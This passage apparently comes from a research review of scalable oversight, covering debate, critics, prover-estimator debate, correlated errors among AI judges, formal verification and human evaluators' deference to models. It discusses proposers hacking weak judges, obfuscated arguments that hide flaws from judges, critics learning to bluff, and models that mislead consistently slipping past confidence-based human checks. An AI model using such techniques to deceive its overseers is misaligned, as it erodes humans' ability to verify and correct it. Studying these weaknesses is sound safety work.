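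The last two columns again show a gap between the accuracy of the agent's answers and that of the judge's verdicts. On the altered digits, the agent in debate named the right class 93% of the time, while the judge, which saw the same four squares but wasn't told the agent's choice, was right only 76% of the time. An opponent had picked half of those squares to make the agent's class look unlikely.

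Debate's advantage also disappeared when the researchers trained the judge on evidence that the agents had selected. When this judge could see the agent's claim, consultants named the right digit 94.4% of the time, and no form of debate did better. In the original theory, debate should help even an ideal judge limited only by computing power, but here it helped only a judge that hadn't been trained on evidence picked to persuade it.

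The experiment shows that an opponent can keep a proposer honest while giving the judge little information, but its results do not apply to debate in general. A judge can learn a good deal about what a picture shows from random squares of it, but little about whether a program works from random lines of its code. The agents also could not give explanations, which are the most useful thing that critics of code and proofs provide.

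### Whether the critic informs the judge or restrains the proposer

A critic can improve a trained model in two ways. It can give the judge information that leads to better verdicts. It can also discourage the proposer from misleading the judge, because training won't reward tricks that the critic would expose. In the second case the judge benefits only indirectly, because the answers it assesses are more honest.

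Critics can clearly inform a judge even when they have no incentive to win. Elasky and colleagues found that, in the three pairings where debate helped, the judge's verdicts improved without any training. The proposers were equally honest in both formats, so the improvement must have come from the critic.

The training experiments give more reason for caution. In Kenton and colleagues' main experiment, the judge's correlation with the truth did not fall, but it did not improve either. The proposer did just as well when its critic was trying to mislead the judge. In the Qwen experiment, the proposer improved while the judge's verdicts got worse. These results would be unlikely if the proposer's progress depended on the critic giving the judge a more accurate picture of each answer.

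Restraint still requires the judge to have some information about whether objections are sound. If attacks succeeded equally often against right and wrong answers, the proposer would gain nothing by being right. In these experiments, a judge could usually tell something about an objection's soundness because the problems had definite answers and the judge could work through part of the algebra. A judge would have less to check in an essay or a research plan, where Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive but unsound arguments to be much harder to recognise.

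A direct test would be to train a proposer with a critic, then have the judge assess the proposer's answers without the critiques. If the verdicts stayed about as accurate, the critic had mainly helped by keeping the proposer honest. If they became much less accurate, the judge had been relying on the critiques. Repeating the test at several points in training would show whether the critic's role changes as the critic learns to bluff.

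Another option is to base the critic's reward on the correct answer. Kenton and colleagues tried this on questions with known answers, keeping the proposer fixed. The critic learned fairly well when rewarded for classifying solutions correctly, but improved only slowly when rewarded for leading the judge to the correct verdict. It could evidently learn to recognize correct solutions but had trouble getting the judge to agree. The judge may have been too hard to sway, or its votes too noisy for the critic to learn from.

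The rules of the task may also have contributed to the problem. The judge had to decide whether the final answer was correct, not whether the reasoning was sound. A solution with a faulty step can still end in the right answer, so even a judge convinced by the critic that a step was wrong had to work out the answer itself, which a weak judge cannot do. If the judge were asked about the reasoning instead, the critic could win by showing a single bad step, but the researchers would need proofs with known flaws to measure the judge's accuracy.

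## Does the help last as the model pulls further ahead of its evaluator?

Most experiments so far pair one stronger model with one weaker judge, so each tests whether help works at a single capability gap. Developers also need to know what happens as the gap widens, and the existing results point in opposite directions. Elasky and colleagues found that a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, which a wider gap makes more likely. But in Kenton and colleagues' 2026 training runs, a lone proposer hacked a deliberately weakened judge faster than it hacked the standard one.

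### Measuring the slope

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how oversight changes with ability. They treated oversight as a contest between an evaluator and a model trying to get past it. Each side has a rating in this contest, and the difference between the two ratings gives the evaluator's chance of success, by the same Elo formula that Khan and colleagues used for debaters. Both ratings depend on general ability, which the researchers took from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare models' answers. They assumed that a rating is flat while a model is too weak to play the game, then rises in a straight line with general ability, and levels off when further ability brings no advantage.

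Suppose an evaluator starts with even odds and stays the same while the model gains 400 points of general ability. That is a big lead, since users would prefer the stronger model's answers about 91% of the time. The evaluator's success rate then depends on how much of the new ability helps the model to win:

| Change in the model's contest rating per point of ability | Evaluator's success rate |
|---|---|
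| −0.25 | 64% |
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 24% |
| 1 | 9% |

Only the negative slope would mean that stronger models make their evaluator more accurate. The condition is easier to meet if the evaluator improves too and the gap stays the same. The evaluator's success rate then does not fall as long as its rating rises at least as steeply as the model's.

In the debate game, two debaters took opposite sides of a question for three rounds, and a judge picked the winner. Thirteen models took part, from Llama 3.2 3B to an early 2025 version of GPT-4o. On questions about common misconceptions, the judges' ratings rose with general ability, while the debaters' ratings stayed flat. Stronger debaters therefore neither helped nor harmed the judges. If they had helped, debaters' ratings would have fallen as their general ability rose. The study's three other games were less favourable to evaluators.

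Engels and colleagues found similar slopes on logic problems and on QuALITY stories that the judge could not see, and mostly flat lines for both sides on yes-or-no questions. The QuALITY result is a little surprising, since Khan and colleagues found that better debaters made judges more accurate on such stories. But Engels and colleagues used only 20 questions from each dataset, so they could easily have missed a modest effect.

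They also calculated how often oversight would succeed if a trusted model oversaw a slightly stronger one, which then oversaw the next. Every step has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply, and two steps that each succeed 80% of the time both succeed 64% of the time. With the best number of steps, they estimate that debate would succeed 51.7% of the time across a gap of 400 points, compared with 50% for a judge guessing at random in a single debate. Their estimates are lower for stronger systems.

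That estimate extrapolates from models that spanned only 274 points, and it assumes that the straight lines continue beyond that range. It is therefore weak evidence about any real system 400 points ahead of its judge. But it shows that an evaluator can end up little better than chance even if stronger debaters never become harder to judge.

### Judges that are far behind

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) directly tested a wide gap between consultants and judges. They collected 620 expert-level multiple-choice questions on which two consultants disagreed and exactly one was right. The judges were two small models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma 3 4B.

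| | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Judge after a debate | 49.2% |
| Judge after hearing the consultants separately | 57.0% |
| Judge after the consultants worked together | 62.1% |
| More accurate consultant, with no judge | 64.6% |

Debate seems to have helped a great deal because it gave judges a shortlist of two answers, one of which was always right. A judge who picked between them at random would have scored 50%, and on average the judges gained nothing from the arguments. Results ranged from 33% to 69% across judges, consultants and question sets.

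When the consultants worked together, they looked for exactly where they disagreed and could change their answers. They agreed in at least 96% of cases, and the judge then accepted the agreed answer at least 99.5% of the time. For one pair of consultants, Jiang and colleagues also tried stronger judges. Collaboration beat debate by 6.3 points with the weakest judges but trailed it by about three points with the stronger ones.

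The method that coped best with a wide gap did so by leaving the judge almost nothing to decide, which makes it only as reliable as the consultants. If they agree on a wrong answer, the judge will approve it. The researchers assume that the consultants are generally trying to be honest.

### Flaws that nobody can locate

A weak judge could do better if the debaters narrowed their dispute to something it could check. In the prime-counting example from the original debate proposal, Bob can do this because he always knows which half of the range Alice has miscounted. But this fails against obfuscated arguments, whose flaw neither debater can find (Barnes and Christiano, *Debate update*, 2020).

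One illustration uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. The honest debater can use a quick test to show that it has smaller factors, but the test doesn't identify them. The opponent claims that there is no factor below some size $X$ and none above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but the honest debater would have to find a factor to know which, and no publicly known method can do that for a number this large. Splitting the range again doesn't help, because the honest debater still doesn't know where to look.

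Judges could learn to distrust this trick. Barnes and Christiano were more worried about less obvious versions, which they could build for every physics question in their experiments with human debaters. A debater with a wrong answer starts with a supporting claim that would probably be true if the answer were right, and has about an even chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater then defends that claim in the same way. After enough steps, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false premises to make the wrong answer look well supported. The debater never needs to know which premises are false.

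To the judge, this dishonest argument looks much like a long honest one. In both cases, one side says the argument is sound and the other says it must contain a mistake somewhere. Every step the judge checks in the honest argument will be correct, but so will almost every step in the dishonest one. If one of the $N$ steps is wrong and the judge checks $k$ of them at random, it finds the mistake with probability $k/N$. Ten checks would find it 10% of the time in an argument of 100 steps, and 0.1% of the time in one of 10,000.

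A wider capability gap probably makes the model's arguments harder to judge. A stronger model can reach a conclusion through concepts and shortcuts that its judge lacks, and replacing those with steps the judge can follow makes the argument longer. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the human-readable version may be too long for the AI to write down, although the AI's own version is short. In Barnes and Christiano's physics debates, two honest arguments had reached about 30 steps each when less than half of the argument was written out. To side with the honest debater at the last step, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim, which Barnes and Christiano considered unreasonable.

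The successful experiments with code and puzzles provide little evidence about this problem, because nobody in them had to search a long argument for a hidden flaw.

### Estimating instead of searching

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a form of debate that doesn't require an opponent to find a flaw it may be unable to find. The prover, Alice, gives an answer and splits the case for it into a few subclaims. The estimator, Bob, says how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. She splits that subclaim further, and they continue until the remaining claim is simple enough for a person to judge.

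Alice gains points when she is right about the direction of Bob's error and loses points when she is wrong, in proportion to the size of the error. In the last round, the error is the difference between Bob's probability and the person's verdict. In earlier rounds, it is the difference between his previous probability and what his new probabilities imply.

Suppose Alice supports a false answer with ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither player knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. Alice picks one and says that 90% is too low, and a person then checks the subclaim. She gains 0.1 if it is true and loses 0.9 if it is false, so on average she gets

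$$0.9 \times 0.1 - 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.$$

Bob has kept Alice from profiting even though he hasn't found the flaw. To beat him, she would have to know more than he does about where it is.

#### What the proof assumes

The guarantee requires Alice to have a *stable* argument, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims cannot overturn the conclusion. If each subclaim switches between true and false with probability at most $\varepsilon$, the conclusion must switch with probability at most $\rho\varepsilon$, where a smaller $\rho$ means a more stable argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies support. A quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to eliminate the majority, so $\rho = 4$. In a proof of 100 steps, one wrong step is enough to make the proof fail, so $\rho = 100$, and a 1% doubt about each step could in the worst case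 add up to certainty that the proof fails.

Alice must also be able to answer all of her own subclaims correctly, and training must bring both players close to their best strategies. Bob needs roughly Alice's abilities and somewhat more computation, so a developer could not simply give his role to an older model that it trusts more. The person at the end can be much weaker than both players.

If a true answer has no stable argument, the method rejects it. The method therefore needs stability to be useful, but an honest Bob can still win on average against a dishonest Alice without it, so instability leads to false rejections rather than false acceptances. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the earlier version's definition of stability that had affected the main theorem.

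The number of debates needed for training matters as the gap between the model and its evaluator widens. Training needs on the order of $\rho^d$ debates before it gets a useful signal, where $d$ is the number of rounds. With $\rho = 4$, that is about 1,000 debates for five rounds and a million for ten. If one false subclaim always makes the answer wrong, $\rho$ equals the number of subclaims at each split, and the method needs about as many debates as the full argument has steps. It can therefore handle a very long argument only if the evidence is redundant.

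#### The attempt to train it

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to play this game on QuALITY questions, with larger models in place of the human judge. Their main prover and estimator, each with one billion parameters, learned little. The estimator's probabilities didn't become reliably more accurate, although training rewarded accuracy. The prover's subclaims drifted from the claims they were meant to support, and its behaviour hardly changed during training. The final judge's verdicts were also noisy, so the rewards were only weakly related to correctness. Models with three and eight billion parameters did no better.

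Guan and Hou argue that this failure is structural and not just a result of using small models, but their evidence is thin. Their prover hardly changed, so it cannot show what a competent one would learn to do. In their sample debate, the estimator gave probabilities near 50% even though it could read the passage. They also used short debates, did not test obfuscated arguments, and acknowledge that their results do not refute the theory. A fair test would start with models that can already split a question sensibly and estimate probabilities well.

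### Judges one generation behind

Developers can also try to keep the gap from growing by using each model to judge its successor. But a judge close in ability to the model it evaluates may make many of the same mistakes.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models' mistakes are. Accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so the measure has to allow for that. A simple version is

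$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}},$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of questions that both models get right or both get wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected if their mistakes were unrelated. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time would match on 82% of questions. If they actually match on 91%, $\kappa$ is 0.5. The researchers' full measure also uses the models' probabilities and treats different wrong answers as disagreement.

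The researchers then had nine models mark written answers by 39 models without seeing the correct solutions. Every judge gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled its own, even after the researchers adjusted for those models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama 3.1 70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Llama model got 51% right and Qwen2.5-7B got 41%.

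In a separate comparison of 130 models, mistakes became more alike as ability rose, even between models from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models (2025)* reports the same trend. Both studies measure similarity with multiple-choice questions, and Goel and colleagues acknowledge that they found a correlation and did not show that similarity causes the leniency. But the trend is a problem for a chain of judges, because it suggests that successive generations will share more blind spots.

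Suppose a new model gets 10 questions out of 100 wrong and its predecessor gets 20 wrong. If their mistakes are unrelated, the older model would have the right answer to about eight of the ten questions the new model misses. If the older model also missed all ten, it would have the right answer to none of them. The accuracy gap is 10 percentage points in both cases.

#### Why more judges may not help

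A panel of judges does not easily solve this. For *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes (2026)*, researchers measured an average correlation of $r = 0.391$ between the errors of nine AI judges. A standard formula gives the number of independent votes that $n$ such judges are worth:

$$\frac{n}{1 + (n - 1)\,r}.$$

These nine judges are equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones, and even an unlimited number of similar judges would be equivalent to no more than $1/r$, or about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, so no way of counting their votes could have corrected those errors.

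Evidence is mixed on whether choosing judges from different companies helps. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found more shared mistakes among models from the same developer, but *Agreement Overstates Evidence (2026)* found that judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same provider. Adding human judges may help more. *The Oracle's Fingerprint (2026)* reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, a Claude model and a Gemini model, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

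A theoretical result also supports looking for judges that differ. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) proves that an evaluator can only certify distinctions it can perceive, and that another evaluator adds something only if it can tell apart two cases that all the others confuse. So if no judge on a panel can tell a sound proof from a subtly broken one, adding more judges that can't either won't help. A critic can still help by showing the panel new evidence, such as an input that makes a program crash.

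### Answers that a machine can check

The gap between model and evaluator matters much less on tasks where the evaluator can be a simple program. When a model writes a proof in Lean, for example, a small program checks whether each step follows. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) points out that it doesn't matter if a model invents nonsense, because the checker rejects any invalid proof. A stronger model can find more valid proofs, but it is no better at getting an invalid one accepted unless it discovers a bug in the checker.

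Computer checking already lets people verify proofs too long for any human to read. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude wrote a complete computer-checked proof of the theorem in 11 days, with 13 million lines of Lean and 29,500 intermediate theorems. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof was 129 pages long, and experts took months to verify it. The computer checks the steps of the new proof, so a reader only has to check that the formal statement is Fermat's theorem and that the proof assumes nothing improper.

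Software is harder because people rarely write down exactly what a program should do. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) starts from existing *fuzz tests* for 123 open-source libraries. These tests feed a program many unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude instead proved that the compiled test programs could not crash on any permitted input, and found bugs along the way that had gone unnoticed for years.

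EconoTimes (2026) reports that the guarantees cover only 239 test entry points and inputs under 64 megabytes, within a model of one type of processor and operating system. They also don't show that a library does its job correctly, since a program that returns the wrong result without crashing would pass. Claude could prove more where a written standard existed. According to OpenNET (2026), it proved that the Linux kernel's version of the compression program zlib follows its published specification.

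With mechanical checking, the evaluator therefore has to check the specification instead of the answer. Suppose a developer asks for a program that sorts a list but requires only that the output be in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, and the checker will accept a proof that it does. A stronger model may be better at finding such loopholes, so the evaluator can fall behind again if people, or weaker models, write careless specifications. But a specification is usually much shorter than the program or proof, and developers can reuse it once they have corrected it.

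Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, using Lean proofs for mathematical subclaims and prover-estimator debate for the rest. Lean would handle proofs, which don't suit this kind of debate because a single wrong step ruins them. Debate would handle questions a computer can't check, such as whether 40 imperfect studies add up to good evidence for a drug. Neither approach covers a claim that nobody can formalise and that has little independent evidence behind it, such as a stronger model's prediction about which research project will succeed.

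## Do human evaluators gain, or do they just defer to the model?

For important decisions, developers will often want a person to judge the claims that no program can check. Yet most experiments on debate and critique since 2024 have used AI judges, which cost far less. Only a few studies tested people, and in several of them the participants did no better than they would have by simply agreeing with the model.

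### The deference test

If a model is right 90% of the time, a person who always agrees with it is also right 90% of the time, without checking anything. If the model's help raises someone's accuracy from 70% to 85%, she still does worse than if she had agreed every time. Help therefore counts as a gain only if the assisted person is more accurate than both the unaided person and the model alone.

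To beat the model, a person has to catch more wrong answers than the number of right answers she rejects. If $x$ is again the share of answers that are right, and $a$ and $b$ the shares of right and wrong ones she accepts, this means

$$(1 - b)(1 - x) > (1 - a)\,x.$$

If a model is right 90% of the time, an evaluator who rejects 5% of its right answers must catch more than 45% of its wrong ones to be more accurate than someone who accepts every answer.

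Many experiments hide this difficulty because the model argues for the wrong answer half the time. Suppose that, under some protocol, people accept 80% of right answers and catch 60% of wrong ones:

| | Model right 50% of the time | Model right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Assisted person | 70% | 78% |
| Person who always agrees | 50% | 90% |

The protocol is 20 points more accurate than deferring to the model in the experiment, but 12 points less accurate in actual use. In use, the model gives nine right answers for every wrong one, so evaluators have many more chances to reject a right answer by mistake than to catch a wrong one.

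A protocol that fails the test can still be useful for training, because the gap between the two acceptance rates is 40 points for the assisted person here and zero for someone who always agrees with the model. But a user who wants the right answer would do better to accept the model's answer. Even in Khan and colleagues' study, human judges were less accurate after debates than GPT-4-Turbo was when it read the hidden stories itself.

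### Debates about contested claims

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* shows how much the design can matter. The researchers recruited 68 people, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones, to judge whether claims about the disease were true. Participants gave a verdict, questioned either two copies of GPT-4o debating the claim or a single copy defending an assigned answer, and then gave a final verdict. Each format had 448 sessions, and the single copy's assigned answer was right in about half of its sessions.

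Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, while accuracy with consultancy barely changed, going from 61.4% to 60.0%. Participants with mainstream views also switched from a right answer to a wrong one less often with debate, in 8.6% of debates compared with 22.9% of consultancies. For sceptics, debate's lead over consultancy was under five points and could have been due to chance. The published version of the study adds claims about the climate and reports an overall lead for debate of 4 to 10 points.

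Participants were more accurate with debate than without help. The main results don't include GPT-4o's accuracy when it answers alone, so they can't show whether participants also beat the model, which is the other half of the deference test.

The breakdown in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* allows a rough estimate of how accurate people would be with a more reliable consultant. In that study, people ended up accepting about 84% of the consultant's right answers and rejecting about 37% of its wrong ones. If they responded the same way to a consultant that was right 90% of the time, they would be right about 79% of the time. Debate would still give about 70%, since each debate has one right side and one wrong side. By this estimate, consultancy is more accurate than debate once the consultant is right more than about 70% of the time.

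People would probably trust a better consultant more, which would bring their accuracy closer to 90% and leave debate further behind. Debate would still be the better source of training ratings, because the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers differ by about 40 points in debate and 21 in consultancy. Debate's advantage in the experiment came from catching wrong answers, but users of a mostly reliable model would also reject many right ones.

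### More research and more confidence in wrong answers

*Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) used a more realistic mix of right and wrong answers. Its model was right on 75% of the questions, and participants knew it was usually but not always right. The two-choice questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language, so few participants could answer from their own knowledge.

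In the first experiment, 192 people recruited online each answered four questions, discussing them with GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked. Half of them first read two arguments by the model, one for each possible answer. Accuracy rose from 55% before the conversation to 71% after it, still significantly below the model's 75%. People who had read both arguments scored 73% and the others 69%, but reading the arguments had no significant overall effect on accuracy. The arguments did help on questions the model got wrong, although the researchers had not planned that comparison in advance.

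For every 100 questions, participants corrected about 9 of the model's 25 mistakes and rejected about 13 of its 75 right answers. Even the corrections overstate their skill, because in 20 of the 72 cases where a participant overcame the model's original mistake, GPT-3.5 gave the right answer when asked again. In 40 others, participants noticed contradictions in the model's replies or combined several replies to work out the answer. If a stronger model made consistent mistakes, participants would have fewer contradictions to notice.

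The second experiment gave people much more time. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks, with about 20 minutes of online research per question. Everyone saw an answer and explanation from GPT-4. Half also received a list of questions, written by GPT-4, that they could research to check its answer.

The group with the list was right 73% of the time and the group without it 74%, so neither beat the model. Ten other people, who did their own research without seeing any AI answer, also averaged 73%. Two of them scored 88% and 90%, higher than any of the 106 assisted participants, and another two scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few for a reliable baseline, but their results give no sign that GPT-4's answers helped.

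After their research, people in both groups became more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. This also happened in the second wave of participants, who earned an extra $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suspect that people became more confident whenever they found support for any of the model's claims. For example, an answer might state three legal rules accurately but apply the wrong one. Someone who looks up all three and finds them correct may trust the conclusion more without having checked it. The smaller AI judge in the experiment with fictional worlds made much the same mistake.

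The researchers attribute the rise to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. This is plausible, but questions that fooled GPT-4 may also have misleading evidence online, which would push people who research them towards the wrong answer even if they hadn't seen the model's. The design doesn't rule this out, but a larger group working without the AI answer could separate the two effects.

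The list of research questions was also weak help, since experts considered only about 40% of its items likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction. Both models date from 2023, and neither experiment tested a full debate or a trained critic. Recchia and colleagues write that their null results "say little regarding the promise of scalable oversight more broadly".

### Knowing when to ask

The best-known positive result is much older. In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) hired ten people to answer multiple-choice questions while chatting with an assistant built at Anthropic. Five answered exam questions from MMLU, which covers many academic and professional subjects. The other five had five minutes for each QuALITY question, too little time to read the story it was about. The researchers left out one person from each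 group who did far better than the others without the assistant, leaving eight.

| | Exam questions | Timed story questions |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with model | 75.4% | 76.8% |

Both groups passed the deference test, scoring about ten points higher than the model. Unlike real evaluators, they saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn which ways of questioning the assistant worked. Excluding the two best performers also removed the people the assistant was least likely to help.

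Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the exam data and found that people who exchanged more messages with the assistant were less likely to be right. They suggest that participants mostly answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest. But harder questions may also lead to longer conversations, so the pattern doesn't prove that participants deferred.

Deferring to the model only when they didn't know the answer could account for people's whole gain. If people working alone guessed among four options whenever they didn't know the answer, their score of 57.2% means that they knew about 43% of the answers. If they had deferred to the model on the rest, and it had been right on 65.6% of those, they would have scored about 80%, which is more than they actually scored with its help. The model was probably less accurate on the questions that people found hard, but deferring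 could still explain the whole gain if it was somewhat less accurate on them.

Someone who follows this strategy never has to detect the model's mistakes. The benefit also shrinks as models improve. With a model that is right 95% of the time, the same person would gain about two points, and with a model that correctly answers every question she can answer herself, she would gain nothing.

The results on the story questions are harder to explain away, because people had no time to learn the answers themselves. Participants reported asking the assistant for a quotation and then searching the passage for it. As in the hidden-story debates, being able to check quotations quickly and reliably seems to have helped a great deal.

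### Fact-checkers who saw only the hard cases

A more recent success came from giving people only the cases where the AI was unsure. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) studied 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini, which trained fact-checkers had labelled accurate or inaccurate. An AI fact-checker based on Gemini 1.5 Pro searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict. It was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 75.1% for 475 people working without its help.

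The researchers ran the AI many times on each sentence and measured its confidence by the share of runs that agreed. On the 280 sentences with the lowest confidence, the AI was right 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of unaided people was right 71.3% of the time. Letting people decide those sentences and the AI decide the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

Jain and colleagues then tried nine ways of helping people with the hard sentences, with about 72 people in each condition. Only showing people the AI's search results and selected quotations, without its reasoning or verdict, significantly improved their accuracy, from 67.3% for individuals working alone to 73.3%. When people also saw the reasoning and verdict, they did better on sentences the AI had judged correctly and worse on those it had got wrong. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), also from Google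 DeepMind, warns that a rater who receives a persuasive explanation might always defer to the assistant. Seeing a case for each side prevented this deference but did not improve accuracy, perhaps because people ignored the long texts.

In a follow-up with 264 people, majority votes based on the search results and quotations brought the accuracy of the whole system to 91.3%. This was higher than both the AI alone and the system with unaided people, so it passes the deference test. Assisted people who judged every sentence did not beat the AI, so the gain depended on dividing the sentences between people and the AI. The researchers chose the confidence threshold on the same sentences they used to measure the result, which may slightly overstate the accuracy. The follow-up was also open to people who had already practised the task.

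Practice mattered a lot. In a later round, more experienced raters scored 82.7% unaided on the full set, and the quotations no longer helped. Showing these raters everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, lowered their accuracy on the hard sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%.

The system also leaves many mistakes unexamined. The AI was wrong on about 236 sentences, but only about 111 of those were among the 280 sent to people. The AI was more confident about the other 125 or so, and no person checked them. An AI that makes the same error in every run appears certain, so this method offers little protection against consistent blind spots or a model that has learned to mislead consistently.

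### How people differ from AI judges

People have limited time and patience. Every form of assistance in Jain and colleagues' study made raters slower, and when Recchia and colleagues told their second wave of freelancers that they could research for longer than 20 minutes, few did. The evaluators whom trained models misled in 2024 had used all the time they were given on the reading task, so more effort doesn't guarantee better verdicts. These studies are weak evidence about fatigue, because people were also learning. A fixed AI judge neither tires nor learns, but people do both, so a short experiment may overestimate how well they judge when tired or underestimate how well they judge with practice.

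People also bring beliefs that are hard to reproduce in a model. In the study of contested claims, the researchers gave GPT-4o each human judge's background and COVID-19 views. With these personas, its accuracy after debates reached 78.5%, compared with 70.1% for people, but it agreed with the person it was imitating on only 66.1% of verdicts. Two judges with those accuracies would agree about 61% of the time even if their mistakes were unrelated. Without personas, GPT-4o was almost exactly as accurate as people and agreed with them slightly more often, at 67.9%. An AI judge that matches people's average accuracy therefore isn't necessarily misled by the same arguments.

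AI judges have their own weaknesses. In the 2025 experiment by Carro and colleagues on moral dilemmas, the AI judge favoured whichever debater spoke second when the debaters took turns. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* tested graders on maths solutions that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. People were only 6% worse at grading these solutions than at solving the problems, while leading models that solved nearly all the problems scored as low as 48% as graders. The models often worked out the answer and checked whether it matched, instead of following the argument. Most oversight experiments would miss this because they test whether the judge's verdict is right, as *FindTheFlaws* (2026) points out, and not whether the judge found the flaw.

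Calibration, how well confidence matches accuracy, may be the most practical difference. Jain and colleagues could divide the work because their AI's confidence, measured over many runs, was a fairly good guide to its accuracy. Human confidence was less dependable when a model was involved. On Bowman and colleagues' exam questions, the assistant raised people's average confidence from 54% to 80%, more than it raised their accuracy, and answers given 99% confidence by their combined vote were right 81% of the time. In the study of contested claims, people were better calibrated with debate than with consultancy but still overconfident, especially when they were more than 80% sure. A developer who keeps only the ratings that people feel sure about, as Khan and colleagues' results seemed to support, may therefore keep more mistakes than expected.
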